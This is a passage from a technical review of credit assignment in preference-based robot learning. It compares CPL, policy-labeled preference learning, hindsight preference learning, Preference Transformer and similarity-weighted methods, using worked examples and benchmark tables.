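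Goal relabeling is already used to train robot policies that follow instructions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a policy's failed attempts with the tasks they did accomplish, then trains on them with reinforcement learning. Few methods seem to combine goal relabeling with comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) cites one, PIPER, for policies that set subgoals for a lower-level controller. No published direct method seems to train on goal-relabeled comparisons.

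Relabeling would be easy to try with CPL. The policy would take the goal as an extra input, and a segment that reached the new goal would be preferred to one that didn't. These comparisons would need no human labor, but CPL would still credit every action in the preferred segment, including any detour on the way to the cup. Hindsight experience replay can learn to distinguish the detour from the direct route because it has a value function, which CPL lacks.

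### The policy that made the recording

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) label each segment with the policy that chose its actions. Their method, PPL, is direct, like CPL. They argue that CPL implicitly treats all recordings as if an optimal policy had made them, and that it can therefore misassign blame.

CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which assumes optimal behavior after the action. Cho and colleagues use the word regret for a different quantity, in which the policy that made the recording also chooses the later actions. The negative of this regret is

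Q_old(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q_old is the expected return from taking action a and then following the old policy.

Suppose two robots are both ten steps from opening the drawer, each step loses one point, and each robot moves one step closer. The first would finish in nine more steps, but the second is clumsy and would need 15. Both moves have an optimal advantage of zero. In Cho and colleagues' formula, the first robot's move scores −10 − (−10) = 0 and the second's scores −16 − (−10) = −6. A person who imagines how each robot will continue should prefer the first. CPL can fit that preference only by lowering the value of the second robot's move, although the move was optimal. PPL can attribute the six-point difference to what the clumsy policy would do later.

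Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch. In their example, an optimal policy does better from one state and a poor policy does better from another. Without policy labels, the recordings seem inconsistent, and the learner wrongly treats the inconsistency as randomness in the environment.

The judge in SP3O also guesses how the current policy would continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use findings from psychology to defend this view of human judgment in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people imagine how an unfinished attempt will continue, so the same segment may win or lose a comparison depending on what they expect. But a person watching a short clip may not know how skilled the policy is, and may expect a better or worse continuation than it would produce.

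### The look-ahead term

To train a policy directly, Cho and colleagues need a formula without Q-functions. They prove that, with the bonus for randomness,

Q_old(s, a) − V*(s) = α [log π*(a|s) − D(s, a)]

D(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^l KL(π_old(·|s_l) ‖ π*(·|s_l)) ]

The sum runs over the steps after the action, l = 1, 2 and so on, and E is the average over the futures the old policy would produce. D measures how far the old policy will depart from the optimal one. If the old policy is optimal, D is zero and only the first term, which is CPL's score, remains.

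Computing D exactly would mean running the old policy many times from every recorded step. Cho and colleagues instead reuse the recording as a single example of the future and average over its next L steps:

D ≈ (1/L) Σ log [π_old(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})]

Here π is the policy in training, which stands in for π*. Setting L to zero removes the term and gives CPL.

If nobody knows which policy made a recording, PPL uses a pseudo-label. It assumes a deterministic policy that always takes the recorded action in each state. The segment's score then becomes

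S = α Σ [ log π(a_t|s_t) + (1/L) Σ log π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) ]

This formula contains the same log-probabilities as CPL's, but counts most of them twice. With L at 10, the first action has a weight of 1, the second 1.1 and the third 1.2. From the eleventh action on, the weight is 2, assuming the look-ahead stops at the end of the segment. Apart from the first ten steps, this is CPL with twice the temperature. The weights depend only on an action's position, so a lost grip at step 30 counts as much as a useful pull at step 40.

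In the approximation above, knowing the old policy changes only the factor that all the actions share. The old policy's probabilities are fixed numbers, so they have no gradient and affect the update only by shifting the difference between the two scores. Suppose CPL gives both verdicts equal probability, and the look-ahead term adds 2 to the winner's lead because the loser came from a clumsy policy. The shared factor then falls from 0.50 to 0.12. PPL assigns less blame to the loser's actions as a result, but it reduces the blame by the same proportion for careless and careful actions.

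In an appendix to the paper, the look-ahead term uses the full KL divergence instead of a log-ratio for the recorded action. This version could help more with credit assignment. For Gaussian policies, the full divergence pulls the new policy toward the old policy's average action in a state, so a random twitch in the recording doesn't affect that part of the update, though the direct CPL term still assigns credit to it.

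### Results with one policy and with two

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six Meta-World tasks as Hejna and colleagues, again with 64-step segments and simulated labels. They recorded new data for the main experiment. The uniform datasets came from one policy per task with a success rate of about 50 percent, and the mixed datasets combined policies with success rates of 20 and 50 percent. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

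| Dataset | Imitating winners | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Uniform, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL had the highest average on all four datasets, with about 6 percent as many parameters as P-IQL. It did better than P-IQL on every dataset for bin picking, button pressing and drawer opening. But P-IQL did better in 10 of the 24 task comparisons, including all four on door opening, by 6 to 10 points, and three of four each on plate slide and sweeping. Cho and colleagues note that PPL earned the highest return on the door task despite its low success rate, and suspect that the task's reward is badly designed.

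PPL did better with sparse comparisons than with dense ones, by 3.5 points on uniform data and almost 9 on mixed data. Cho and colleagues think PPL benefits more from a wide range of recorded behavior than from many comparisons of the same segments. They describe this as a difference from the baselines, but P-IQL also did about 6 points better with sparse comparisons on both kinds of data, and CPL did 6 points better on mixed data.

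If ignoring the old policy is what harms CPL, PPL's lead over CPL should be larger on mixed data than on uniform data, where a single policy made all the recordings for a task. It is larger, but only by 5 or 6 points, and PPL already leads by 17 to 21 points on uniform data. The pseudo-label results raise a similar doubt. Replacing the true policy labels with pseudo-labels lowered PPL's performance only slightly on uniform data, even though it makes PPL's score nearly the same as CPL's with a higher temperature. Both methods used a temperature of 0.1, so running CPL at 0.2 would be a useful control. On mixed data, pseudo-labels lowered performance much more, which is better evidence that the true labels help.

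The simulated labels don't quite match PPL's theory either. Cho and colleagues estimated regret with values from a policy that always succeeded, so the labels seem to measure departure from optimal behavior in CPL's sense rather than what the old policy would probably have done next. A stronger test would use labels that account for that too.

### Why CPL did worse than in its own paper

CPL's success rate averaged about 67 percent in Hejna and colleagues' experiments but only 51 percent on Cho and colleagues' uniform data, where even imitating the winning segments did better. The difference varies widely between tasks. With dense comparisons, CPL's success rate fell from 80 to 23 percent on bin picking and from 80 to 29 percent on door opening, but rose from 25 to 64 percent on button pressing. The recordings probably explain the rise, since the policy that made the original button-pressing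 recordings succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

Cho and colleagues say they prepared their data differently from Hejna and colleagues in two ways. Hejna and colleagues cut off each recording after the robot succeeded, so that segments of an arm resting beside an open drawer wouldn't dominate. Cho and colleagues kept the rest of each recording. Hejna and colleagues also gave all the recordings to the algorithm that learned the values for the labels, which made the values more accurate on those recordings. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier.

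The policies also differed. Hejna and colleagues used larger networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, and found that dropout helped all their methods. In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues used smaller networks without dropout. Every method in that experiment had the same labels, but CPL may have been more sensitive than the other methods to network size and dropout.

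PPL's advantage over CPL almost disappears on the original CPL datasets. When Cho and colleagues reran CPL on these datasets with its original settings, it averaged 64.0 percent with dense comparisons and 61.9 percent with sparse ones. PPL scored 65.0 and 63.1 percent, slightly below the averages that Hejna and colleagues reported for CPL. PPL may therefore handle noisy labels or long stretches after success better than CPL, but the experiments don't show that it assigns credit to the right steps.

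### The future that followed

A person's verdict can also depend on luck. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a gamble. In the first state, an agent can take a risky action, which leads to a good state 10 percent of the time and a bad state 90 percent of the time, or a safe action, which always leads to a neutral state. The safe action has the higher expected return. The data contain four comparisons:

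- The risky action with a good outcome beats the safe action, twice.
- The risky action with a good outcome beats the risky action with a bad one.
- The safe action beats the risky action with a bad outcome.

Each verdict is right about the outcomes. But the risky action ends well three of the five times it appears in these segments, far more often than one time in ten. An ordinary reward model gives the action part of the credit for each good outcome.

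CPL makes the same mistake. Only the first state offers a choice, so a segment's score depends only on the first action. The risky action beats the safe one twice and loses once, and the third comparison cancels out. With the temperature at 1, CPL learns to gamble two thirds of the time. (If people judged by regret, as CPL assumes, they would prefer the safe action even to a gamble that paid off.)

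Gao and colleagues make an action's reward depend on the future that follows it. For example, they score the risky action given that it led to the good state. They first train a variational autoencoder on a large set of unlabeled recordings. This network compresses the k steps after an action into a short code. A reward model then takes the state, the action and this code as input and learns from the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. To get a single reward for each action, they sample likely futures from the autoencoder and average the rewards.

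The table shows what one update with a step size of 1 does in the gambling example, if all the rewards start at zero and can change separately.

| Reward | Without the future | With the future |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, good outcome | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky action, bad outcome | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risky action, average over likely futures | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| Safe action | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.0 = −0.75, so the safe action now has the higher reward. The comparisons alone couldn't have corrected the mistake, because only the unlabeled recordings show how rare the good outcome is. Gao and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model 500 times. Every model predicted all the verdicts correctly, but the ordinary one overvalued the risky action in almost half the runs, while their model consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

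A robot takes a similar gamble when it grips a handle loosely and the grip holds one time in ten. A person who sees the successful attempt will rightly prefer it, but the robot shouldn't learn to grip loosely. Averaging over futures helps here because the same action can lead to different outcomes. It helps less when the outcome is predictable but it's hard to tell which of 64 actions caused it.

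Hindsight preference learning first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on the averaged rewards. A direct method such as CPL could also use averaging. It could train a model to predict verdicts, sample several likely futures after each first action, and use the average prediction as the label. In the gambling example, the risky action would then beat the safe one only 10 percent of the time, and CPL would gamble 10 percent of the time instead of 67. This approach seems to be untested, and it would work only if the sampled futures were realistic. In Gao and colleagues' tests, looking further ahead generally helped up to a point, after which performance fluctuated or fell, probably because long futures are hard to represent.

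### Predicted verdicts on unlabeled segments

People can label a few hundred pairs of segments, but a robot may have recorded many thousands of segments. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) use 100 to 500 human comparisons to train a model that predicts which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They then draw pairs from the unlabeled recordings, label each pair with the predicted winner, and train the policy on these predicted labels.

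An and colleagues chose a predictor that doesn't score single steps because people may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest, which a sum of step rewards represents poorly. They also add a smoothness penalty that pushes the predicted probability toward 0.5 when two segments come from the same trajectory and start only a few steps apart. Without it, the predictor often strongly preferred one of two almost identical segments. The penalty is usually sensible, but it can be wrong if the robot drops an object at the end of one segment and the other segment stops just before the drop.

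For the policy, they measure the distance between a segment and what the policy would have done:

d = average over steps of E‖a_π − a‖

L = −log [ exp(−d_win) / (exp(−d_win) + exp(−λ d_lose)) ]

Here a is the recorded action, a_π is an action drawn from the policy, and E is the average over such draws. Hejna and colleagues adapted CPL's λ from this loss, which also gives every step in a segment the same factor.

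CPL squares the distance, but An and colleagues don't, and this difference matters for robots with many joints. For a policy that always takes the same action in a state, the total size of the pull toward a winning action no longer depends on how far away the action is, so an unusual twitch gets no extra weight. The total is also the same whether the action has 4 components or 24. However, the joint that determined the verdict still shares the update with all the others.

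This may have helped on a task where a 24-joint simulated hand turns a pen. An and colleagues' method averaged 75.7 points over two datasets, compared with 48.0 for Preference Transformer and 52.6 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. They suspect that learning values is difficult with so many action dimensions. They didn't test squared distances, so it's unclear how much the choice of distance contributed.

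In the earlier tests of CPL on human judgments, Hejna and colleagues used An and colleagues' code and predictor but replaced the policy loss with CPL's. The next table compares scores on four datasets of simulated hopping and walking robots, where 100 is about an expert's level. All the methods learned from the same human comparisons, 500 for each "replay" dataset and 100 for each "expert" dataset. The last three columns give Preference Transformer's scores as each group of researchers measured them.

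| Dataset | An and colleagues | CPL | Hindsight preference learning | Preference Transformer (An) | Preference Transformer (Gao) | Preference Transformer (Hejna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, replay | 73 | 72 | 83 | 60 | 77 | 79 |
| Hopping, expert | 107 | 109 | 104 | 68 | 79 | 87 |
| Walking, replay | 51 | 48 | 64 | 43 | 64 | 77 |
| Walking, expert | 109 | 109 | 109 | 110 | 102 | 110 |
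| Average | 85 | 85 | 90 | 70 | 81 | 88 |

An and colleagues' method and CPL scored within 3 points of each other on every dataset. The two methods used the same predictor but different policy losses, which suggests that the predictor and the recordings mattered more here than the exact form of the loss.

One can conclude little from small differences between papers in the table. Preference Transformer averaged 70, 81 or 88, depending on who ran it. It trails CPL by 15 points in An and colleagues' measurements but leads it by 3 in Hejna and colleagues'. Results differ even more on one of the pen task's two datasets, where hindsight preference learning scored 71. Preference Transformer scored 11 there when Gao and colleagues ran it, and 53 when An and colleagues ran it with the same human labels.

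### More comparisons from the same answers

A predictor can use 100 human answers to label millions of pairs. However, 100 choices between two options contain at most 100 bits, and the predicted labels add no information from the person. Any other information in the labels comes from the recordings and from how the predictor generalizes.

In the earlier example with two-step segments, people preferred {g, n} to {b, m} 88 percent of the time, although only g mattered. This gave one equation:

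(g − b) + (n − m) = 2

Suppose the unlabeled recordings also contain {g, m} and {b, n}, which nobody has compared. If the predictor has learned to value g and n equally, it will give each segment a 50 percent chance of winning. This adds a second equation:

(g − b) − (n − m) = 0

The two equations have exactly one solution, g − b = 1 and n − m = 1, but the true values are 2 and 0. If the predictor had given all the credit to n, the solution would have been 0 and 2. Relabeling has filled in the missing row of the comparison matrix with the predictor's guess about how to divide the credit, which is what the learner needed to find out.

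If the predictor recognizes a clean grasp in a recording that no person has judged, the policy can learn from that grasp in a new setting, alongside different harmless movements. More varied pairs help average those movements out. But the predictor must first have learned that the grasp was the reason for the earlier verdicts, and the human answers may not show this. Even then, it gives only one verdict per pair, which the policy loss again spreads over every step.

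An and colleagues also treat every prediction as certain, so a pair with a predicted probability of 0.51 gets the same label as one with 0.99. They list the missing confidence information and the lack of a model for human labeling errors as limitations. Training on the probabilities would at least keep near-ties from counting as clear wins. The uncertain pairs are also the most worth showing to a person. In the two-step example, repeated human comparisons of {g, m} with {b, n} would settle how to divide the credit, but more predicted labels would only repeat the predictor's estimate.

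## Can a method find the decisive steps without a person pointing them out?

Labels from a predictor repeat the division of credit the predictor has already learned. To find out which steps decided a verdict, a method needs other evidence, such as a demonstration or the physics of the task, or a way to extract more information from the verdicts. Researchers have tried all of these with reward models. A direct method such as CPL could also use the resulting step weights, but they can change which policy it learns.

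### Weights learned from the verdicts

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argue that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, so a few steps may decide a verdict. They therefore score a segment by a weighted sum of rewards:

S = Σ w_t r_t

This takes the place of the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. A Transformer computes both factors. The reward r_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment:

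w_t = (1/H) Σ_i [ exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j) ]

For each of the H steps, the network computes two short lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The larger the dot product q_i · k_t, the more the network draws on step t when it processes step i. The fraction it draws from step t is called an attention weight. Averaging this fraction over i gives one weight for each step t, and these weights sum to one.

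The network learns the weights and rewards together from the comparisons alone, so a large weight marks a responsible step only if the weights that best predict the verdicts are also the ones people used. The verdicts can't confirm this, because the network's predictions depend only on the sum of each step's weight times its reward. A step with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −1 lowers the score by 0.5, and so does a step with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −5. After training, Kim and colleagues drop the weights and pass only the rewards to implicit Q-learning, which would treat the second step as five times as bad as the first.

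The researchers tested the method on an ant robot in a maze, on hopping and walking robots, and on a simulated arm. They labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, and also created simulated labels by adding up the true rewards. The table gives average scores, which for the arm are success rates in percent. The LSTM is another network that takes earlier steps into account, but it gives every step equal weight.

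| Task | Labels | Plain reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Ant in a maze | Simulated | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | Simulated | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Arm | Simulated | 77 | 73 | 78 |

In the maze, Preference Transformer beats the plain model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 with simulated ones. The simulated judge counts every step equally, so most of this lead probably doesn't come from modeling which moments people care about. On the arm, the lead is only 2 points. Kim and colleagues didn't test the same Transformer with equal weights, a comparison that would have shown how much the weights contribute.

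The more direct evidence comes from plots of two maze segments. The weights spiked when the ant turned toward the goal in one segment and when it flipped over in the other. Good credit assignment would look like this, but two segments are too few to tell how often it happens.

### What a world model attends to

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf take the weights from a world model rather than from the comparisons. The world model is a network trained to predict the robot's next state from the states and actions so far. It is also a Transformer, so it has attention weights. The importance α_t of a step is the attention weight on that step's state and action when the model predicts what follows the segment, averaged over the network's layers.

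These weights don't enter the Bradley-Terry sum. They multiply the segment's predicted total reward G = Σ r_t to give a target for each step, and a second loss pulls the rewards toward these targets:

L = L_preference + λ × average of (r_t − α_t G)²

Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps that best predict the future are also the ones people attend to when they judge, but acknowledge that this may not hold for every person. It is also unclear why the model should attend to a slip, since in a simulated arm task the latest state contains nearly everything needed to predict the next one, including where the object ended up.

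Even if the model attends to the slip, the formula can give it the wrong sign. Suppose the slip has an importance of 0.5. If the segment's total is −2, the slip's target is −1, which is reasonable. But if the total is +2 because the rest of the segment went well, the slip's target is +1, the highest of any step. The comparisons can't determine the sign of the total, because adding a constant to every reward can change that sign without changing any comparison between segments of equal length.

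The method still improved learning on six Meta-World tasks and three simulated walking and running tasks, with simulated labels and five runs each. Verma and Metcalf divided each policy's success rate by that of a policy trained on the true reward, then averaged the result over all of training, so faster learning raises the score. On Meta-World, their method scored 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the two-phase algorithm they built on. On the walking and running tasks, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE.

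They also ran the control missing from *Preference Transformer*, giving every step equal importance. The extra loss then did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, and clearly worse than with the attention weights. Sharpening the weights made no further difference. On a window-opening task, their method with a fifth of the labels wrong outperformed PEBBLE with none wrong.

When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the robot learned nothing. They conclude that knowing the important states isn't enough for learning. But this failure was almost inevitable under their formula, because a reward of zero at every step satisfies the extra loss perfectly. The test therefore provides little evidence about the quality of the weights.

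### Steps that resemble a demonstration

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes search-based preference weighting (SPW), which compares each step with an expert demonstration. For every state and action in a segment, the algorithm finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d_t between them. The weights are

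w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/τ)

The weights multiply the rewards inside the Bradley-Terry score, as in Preference Transformer, but they stay fixed while the reward model learns. A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the most expert-like step, and a very high one makes the weights equal. The method assumes that a segment's most expert-like steps determine whether it is preferred.

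The researchers tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks with one demonstration and 100 or 200 simulated labels. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks. LiRE learns from ranked lists of segments instead of separate pairs. In this test, D-REX also uses the demonstration, by adding artificial comparisons between the demonstration and ordinary recordings.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
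|---|---|---|
| Inverse preference learning | 24 | 29 |
| Preference Transformer | 34 | 39 |
| Plain reward model | 45 | 42 |
| D-REX | 47 | 45 |
| LiRE | 54 | 56 |
| SPW | 62 | 69 |

SPW beat the plain reward model on every task. With 100 labels, the largest difference was on closing a box, where success rose from 2 to 47 percent. Imitating the demonstration alone gave 18 percent there, so the comparisons and the demonstration complement each other. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW succeeded 56 percent of the time on the box task and 70 percent on sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19 and 39 percent for Preference Transformer. The test with human labels didn't include equal weights.

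With simulated labels, a temperature of 0.7 worked best, and equal weights did clearly worse than any unequal weights tested. How the weights are used in the loss also matters. When the researchers used the same weights to redistribute the segment's total, as Verma and Metcalf do, success averaged 36 percent across three tasks with 200 labels, compared with 61 percent for SPW and 32 percent for the plain reward model. They suspect that the extra loss from redistribution conflicts with the preference loss.

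To check the credit assignment itself, the SPW paper compares the learned rewards with the true ones. The plain model's rewards were almost flat within a segment, as one might expect from a loss that pushes every step equally. SPW's distribution of rewards was much closer to the true distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.48, compared with 4.46 for the plain model. But shuffling the rewards among the steps would leave this number unchanged, so it doesn't show that the right steps got the high rewards. The paper's plots of rewards within individual segments are better evidence, though again there are only a few.

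None of the three methods was tested with deliberately bad weights. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, compares weights that favor critical calculations over filler words against random weights and against inverted weights, which favor the filler. If random weights helped a robot as much as inferred ones, the benefit couldn't come from finding the decisive steps.

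### A slip at step 4

Suppose a five-step segment shows an arm opening a drawer. The gripper closes on the handle at step 3, slips off at step 4 and closes again at step 5. The demonstration contains no slip, so step 4 is far from anything in it. The table uses made-up distances and a temperature of 0.7.

| Step | Event | Distance | Equal weight | Similarity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand approaches | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
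| 2 | Hand reaches the handle | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Gripper closes | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Gripper slips | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Gripper closes again | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If this segment wins because the arm opens the drawer despite the slip, similarity weights are a big improvement because they cut the slip's share of the credit from 20 to 2 percent.

If the segment loses because of the slip, the same weights give the slip only 2 percent of the blame and raise the share of the first three steps, which were all fine, from 60 to 82 percent. Suppose the winning segment has the same first three steps and no slip. With equal weights, the upward and downward pushes on the rewards for these steps cancel. With similarity weights, these steps make up about 60 percent of the winner's weight but 82 percent of the loser's, so the first update lowers the rewards for a good approach and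 a good grasp.

If the mistake is smaller, such as the gripper closing slightly too early, the state and action may still be close to the demonstration even though the grasp fails. The mistake then gets about the same weight as the steps around it, which is no better than weighting all the steps equally.

SPW's results suggest that such errors don't dominate in its Meta-World data. This may be because many losing segments look nothing like the demonstration at any step. Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the weights, so a segment that is equally bad at every step gets equal weights, which is appropriate.

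One remedy is to reverse the rule for losing segments, so that the steps least like the demonstration get the most blame. The slip's share of the blame would be 73 percent with exp(+d_t/τ) in place of exp(−d_t/τ). The reversed rule seems to be untested. It would also assign blame to a harmless detour or an unusual but clever recovery, and many good actions will look unusual when there is only one demonstration.

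### The same weights in CPL

A weighted version of CPL would score a segment by

S = α Σ w_t log π(a_t|s_t)

It makes sense to scale the weights to average one, since weights that sum to one would lower the temperature, as averaging does. Each action's term in the gradient is then multiplied by its own weight w_t and by the shared factor 1 − P. The discount in CPL's original formula is already such a weight, but it depends only on an action's position. Hejna and colleagues list the need to know the judge's discount as a limitation, and any other step weight has the same problem.

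The earlier calculation for Gaussian policies shows how much good weights could save. For a robot with D joints and a decisive step with weight w_d, the useful part of the averaged update equals the random part after

N ≈ 1.57 × D × Σ w_t² / w_d²

comparisons. For 64 steps of a 7-joint arm with equal weights, this gives the earlier figure of about 700. If the decisive step has five times the weight of every other step, about 40 comparisons are enough. If it has a fifth of the weight of the others, as a slip easily could with similarity weights, the number rises to about 17,000.

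*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds weights to DPO for language models and proves that the weighted estimates have lower variance if the unimportant tokens have weights below one. This condition matters because, according to the formula for N, reducing the random part helps only if the weights don't reduce the useful part even more.

### Does the link to the optimal policy survive?

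If people judge by a weighted sum of advantages, and the learner is given the weights, CPL can still replace each optimal advantage A* with α log π*. The optimal policy then assigns the correct probability to each verdict, so it minimizes the weighted loss.

It may not be the only policy that does. Hejna and colleagues' proof requires exp(A*), at temperature 1, to sum to one over the actions in a state. With a weight other than one in the exponent, the sum is generally not one. A different argument works for positive weights that depend only on a step's position. If two segments differ only in their last action, everything else cancels, so the verdicts determine the difference between the two actions' advantages. The requirement that probabilities sum to one then fixes the level of the advantages.

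The weights in SPW and Preference Transformer depend on the whole segment. Changing the last action also changes the weights of all the earlier steps, so their terms do not cancel and the argument fails. A guarantee for such weights would need a new proof.

If people judge by ordinary regret, as CPL assumes, unequal weights lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier example, the good action g is 2 better than the bad action b, and CPL learns to choose it 88 percent of the time. If people compare the two actions directly but the loss gives this state a weight of 2, the log-probabilities need to differ by only 1 to fit the judgments, and the policy chooses g just 73 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.5, it chooses g 98 percent of the time. A high weight speeds up learning at first but makes the final policy less likely to choose the better action.

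Weights that favor particular actions are worse. Suppose actions n and m are equally good, so people prefer each half the time, but n resembles the demonstration and has a weight of 1, while m has a weight of 0.1. The loss is then lowest when log π(n) = 0.1 log π(m). If these are the only two actions, the policy chooses n about 84 percent of the time rather than half the time.

Weighted CPL would still produce a policy that is optimal for some reward function, because that property requires only that the probabilities sum to one. To recover the policy the judge wants, the weights must describe how the judge decided. Similarity weights probably don't, because they imply that a judge who has just watched a gripper slip hardly took the slip into account.

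### Direct methods with step weights

No direct method published for robots in 2025 or 2026 seems to use inferred step weights. Xu and colleagues split the comparison by task stage, and PAWS weights every step in a segment equally.

The closest examples come from language models. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each log-ratio in DPO's sum by a weight. To set the weights, they ask the language model to judge which of two responses is better and measure its attention to each token as it answers. They do this twice, with the responses in opposite orders, to reduce the effect of position. Their method beat SimPO, a strong baseline, by up to 4 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

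Huang and colleagues derive their loss from a version of reinforcement learning that also weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they call the resulting policy only near-optimal. They note that the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference on important tokens than on unimportant ones, much as a high weight makes the policy less decisive in the example above. They argue that this protects against over-optimizing the tokens that matter most to the reward.

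*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer to robotics because its agents operate phone apps in a series of steps. The method aligns two recordings step by step and gives more weight to the pairs of steps that relate to the user's privacy preferences. It also masks the placeholders that the alignment inserts when one recording is longer. Robot recordings would be harder to align because the movements are continuous and rarely correspond step for step.

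A robot version of Huang and colleagues' approach would be fairly easy to try by training Preference Transformer on the comparisons, keeping its step weights instead of discarding them, and using them to weight the steps in CPL's sum. But the weights would still come from the same comparisons, so they could repeat a mistaken division of credit.

*NORA-1.5* (2025) avoids step weights by comparing several candidate actions for the same observation. A world model estimates how well each candidate leads toward the goal, and a second score measures how close it is to the expert's recorded action. The VLA then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Each pair covers only a short run of actions, so there is much less credit to divide, but the preferences come from these two scores instead of a person.

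## What does denser human feedback add, and what does it cost?

A person who watches the two drawer recordings can tell which one is better and also sees the gripper lose the handle. They could name that fault, mark when it happened, or take the controls and close the gripper properly. The table orders five forms of feedback by how precisely each locates a fault.

| Form of feedback | What the person does | What remains unclear |
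|---|---|---|
| Segment comparison | Chooses the better of two recordings | Which steps mattered, and in what respect |
| Comparison on a named aspect | Chooses the better recording for speed, care or another quality | Which steps mattered |
| Marked moment | Points to the stretch where something went wrong | What the robot should have done, and whether the cause came earlier |
| Takeover | Takes the controls and repairs the task | Which earlier actions made the takeover necessary |
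| Corrected action | Gives a better action for one state | How much better it is, and where else it would help |

### Comparisons on a named aspect

Someone might prefer the first drawer recording for its progress and the second for its clean grasp. These two preferences push the probabilities of the same actions in opposite directions. If the policy gives both recordings equal probability at the start, the two updates cancel and plain CPL learns nothing from the pair. To use both preferences, the learner has to take the name of the aspect being judged as an input.

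Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, do this with a reward model. Annotators watch two whole trajectories and say which is better on each aspect, or that they are equal. On one task they also named the aspects themselves. The score of a trajectory τ on an aspect l is

r(τ, l) = Σ g(o_1, …, o_i, l)

where g scores step i from the observations o up to that step. The usual Bradley-Terry loss fits these scores separately for each aspect. The policy then imitates all the recorded actions, with the trajectory's total scores as extra inputs, and a user can later request high scores.

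In a recording of a robot setting a table, the learned rewards for each item were concentrated around the moment the robot placed it. A model trained on overall verdicts instead gave a large reward near the end, when the robot had completed nothing. This is only one recording. The policy also doesn't receive the finer credit, because every action in a trajectory comes with the same total scores, much as in PAWS.

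On four real-world tasks, with 20 attempts per method on each, the method's success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. On a simulated task with two objects, it succeeded 84 percent of the time. Using overall verdicts instead gave a success rate of 73 percent with the same number of pairs and 79 percent with the same number of labels. The difference between 79 and 84 percent is within the margin of error.

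Another simulated task shows more clearly the benefit of judging aspects separately. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy trained on separate aspects took about 35 percent less time than one trained on the same number of overall verdicts.

Asking for labels on several aspects of a pair also spreads the time spent watching over more labels. In a task of putting toast on a plate, 295 pairs yielded about 1,477 labels, or five per pair. Torne and colleagues found that people provided each label about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall verdict. At that rate, five labels take about 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict.

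### From a written reason to a moment

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) ask people to explain their choices in writing. GPT-4, a large language model, identifies features in each explanation from a fixed list, such as speed or distance to people. It labels each feature it finds by whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low. If someone writes that the robot came too close to people, a search finds the stretch of the preferred recording where that distance was smallest. An extra loss then lowers the rewards for that stretch.

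This feedback can correct a fault inside a winning segment, which a plain comparison can't do. For example, a person could prefer the first drawer recording but add that the robot lost its grip in it. The search would still need a feature that detects the slip, such as the distance between gripper and handle. The feedback also marks only the preferred recording, so the clean grasp in the other one would get no credit.

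In simulated tests with a reaching arm and a half-cheetah, PREDILECT learned faster from 200 comparisons than a standard method did from 400. But the simulated explanations were taken directly from the feature values, and the half-cheetah's feature was its forward speed, which makes up most of its reward. With only the marked stretches and no comparisons, the half-cheetah's final return was 635, compared with 2,378 when it had both.

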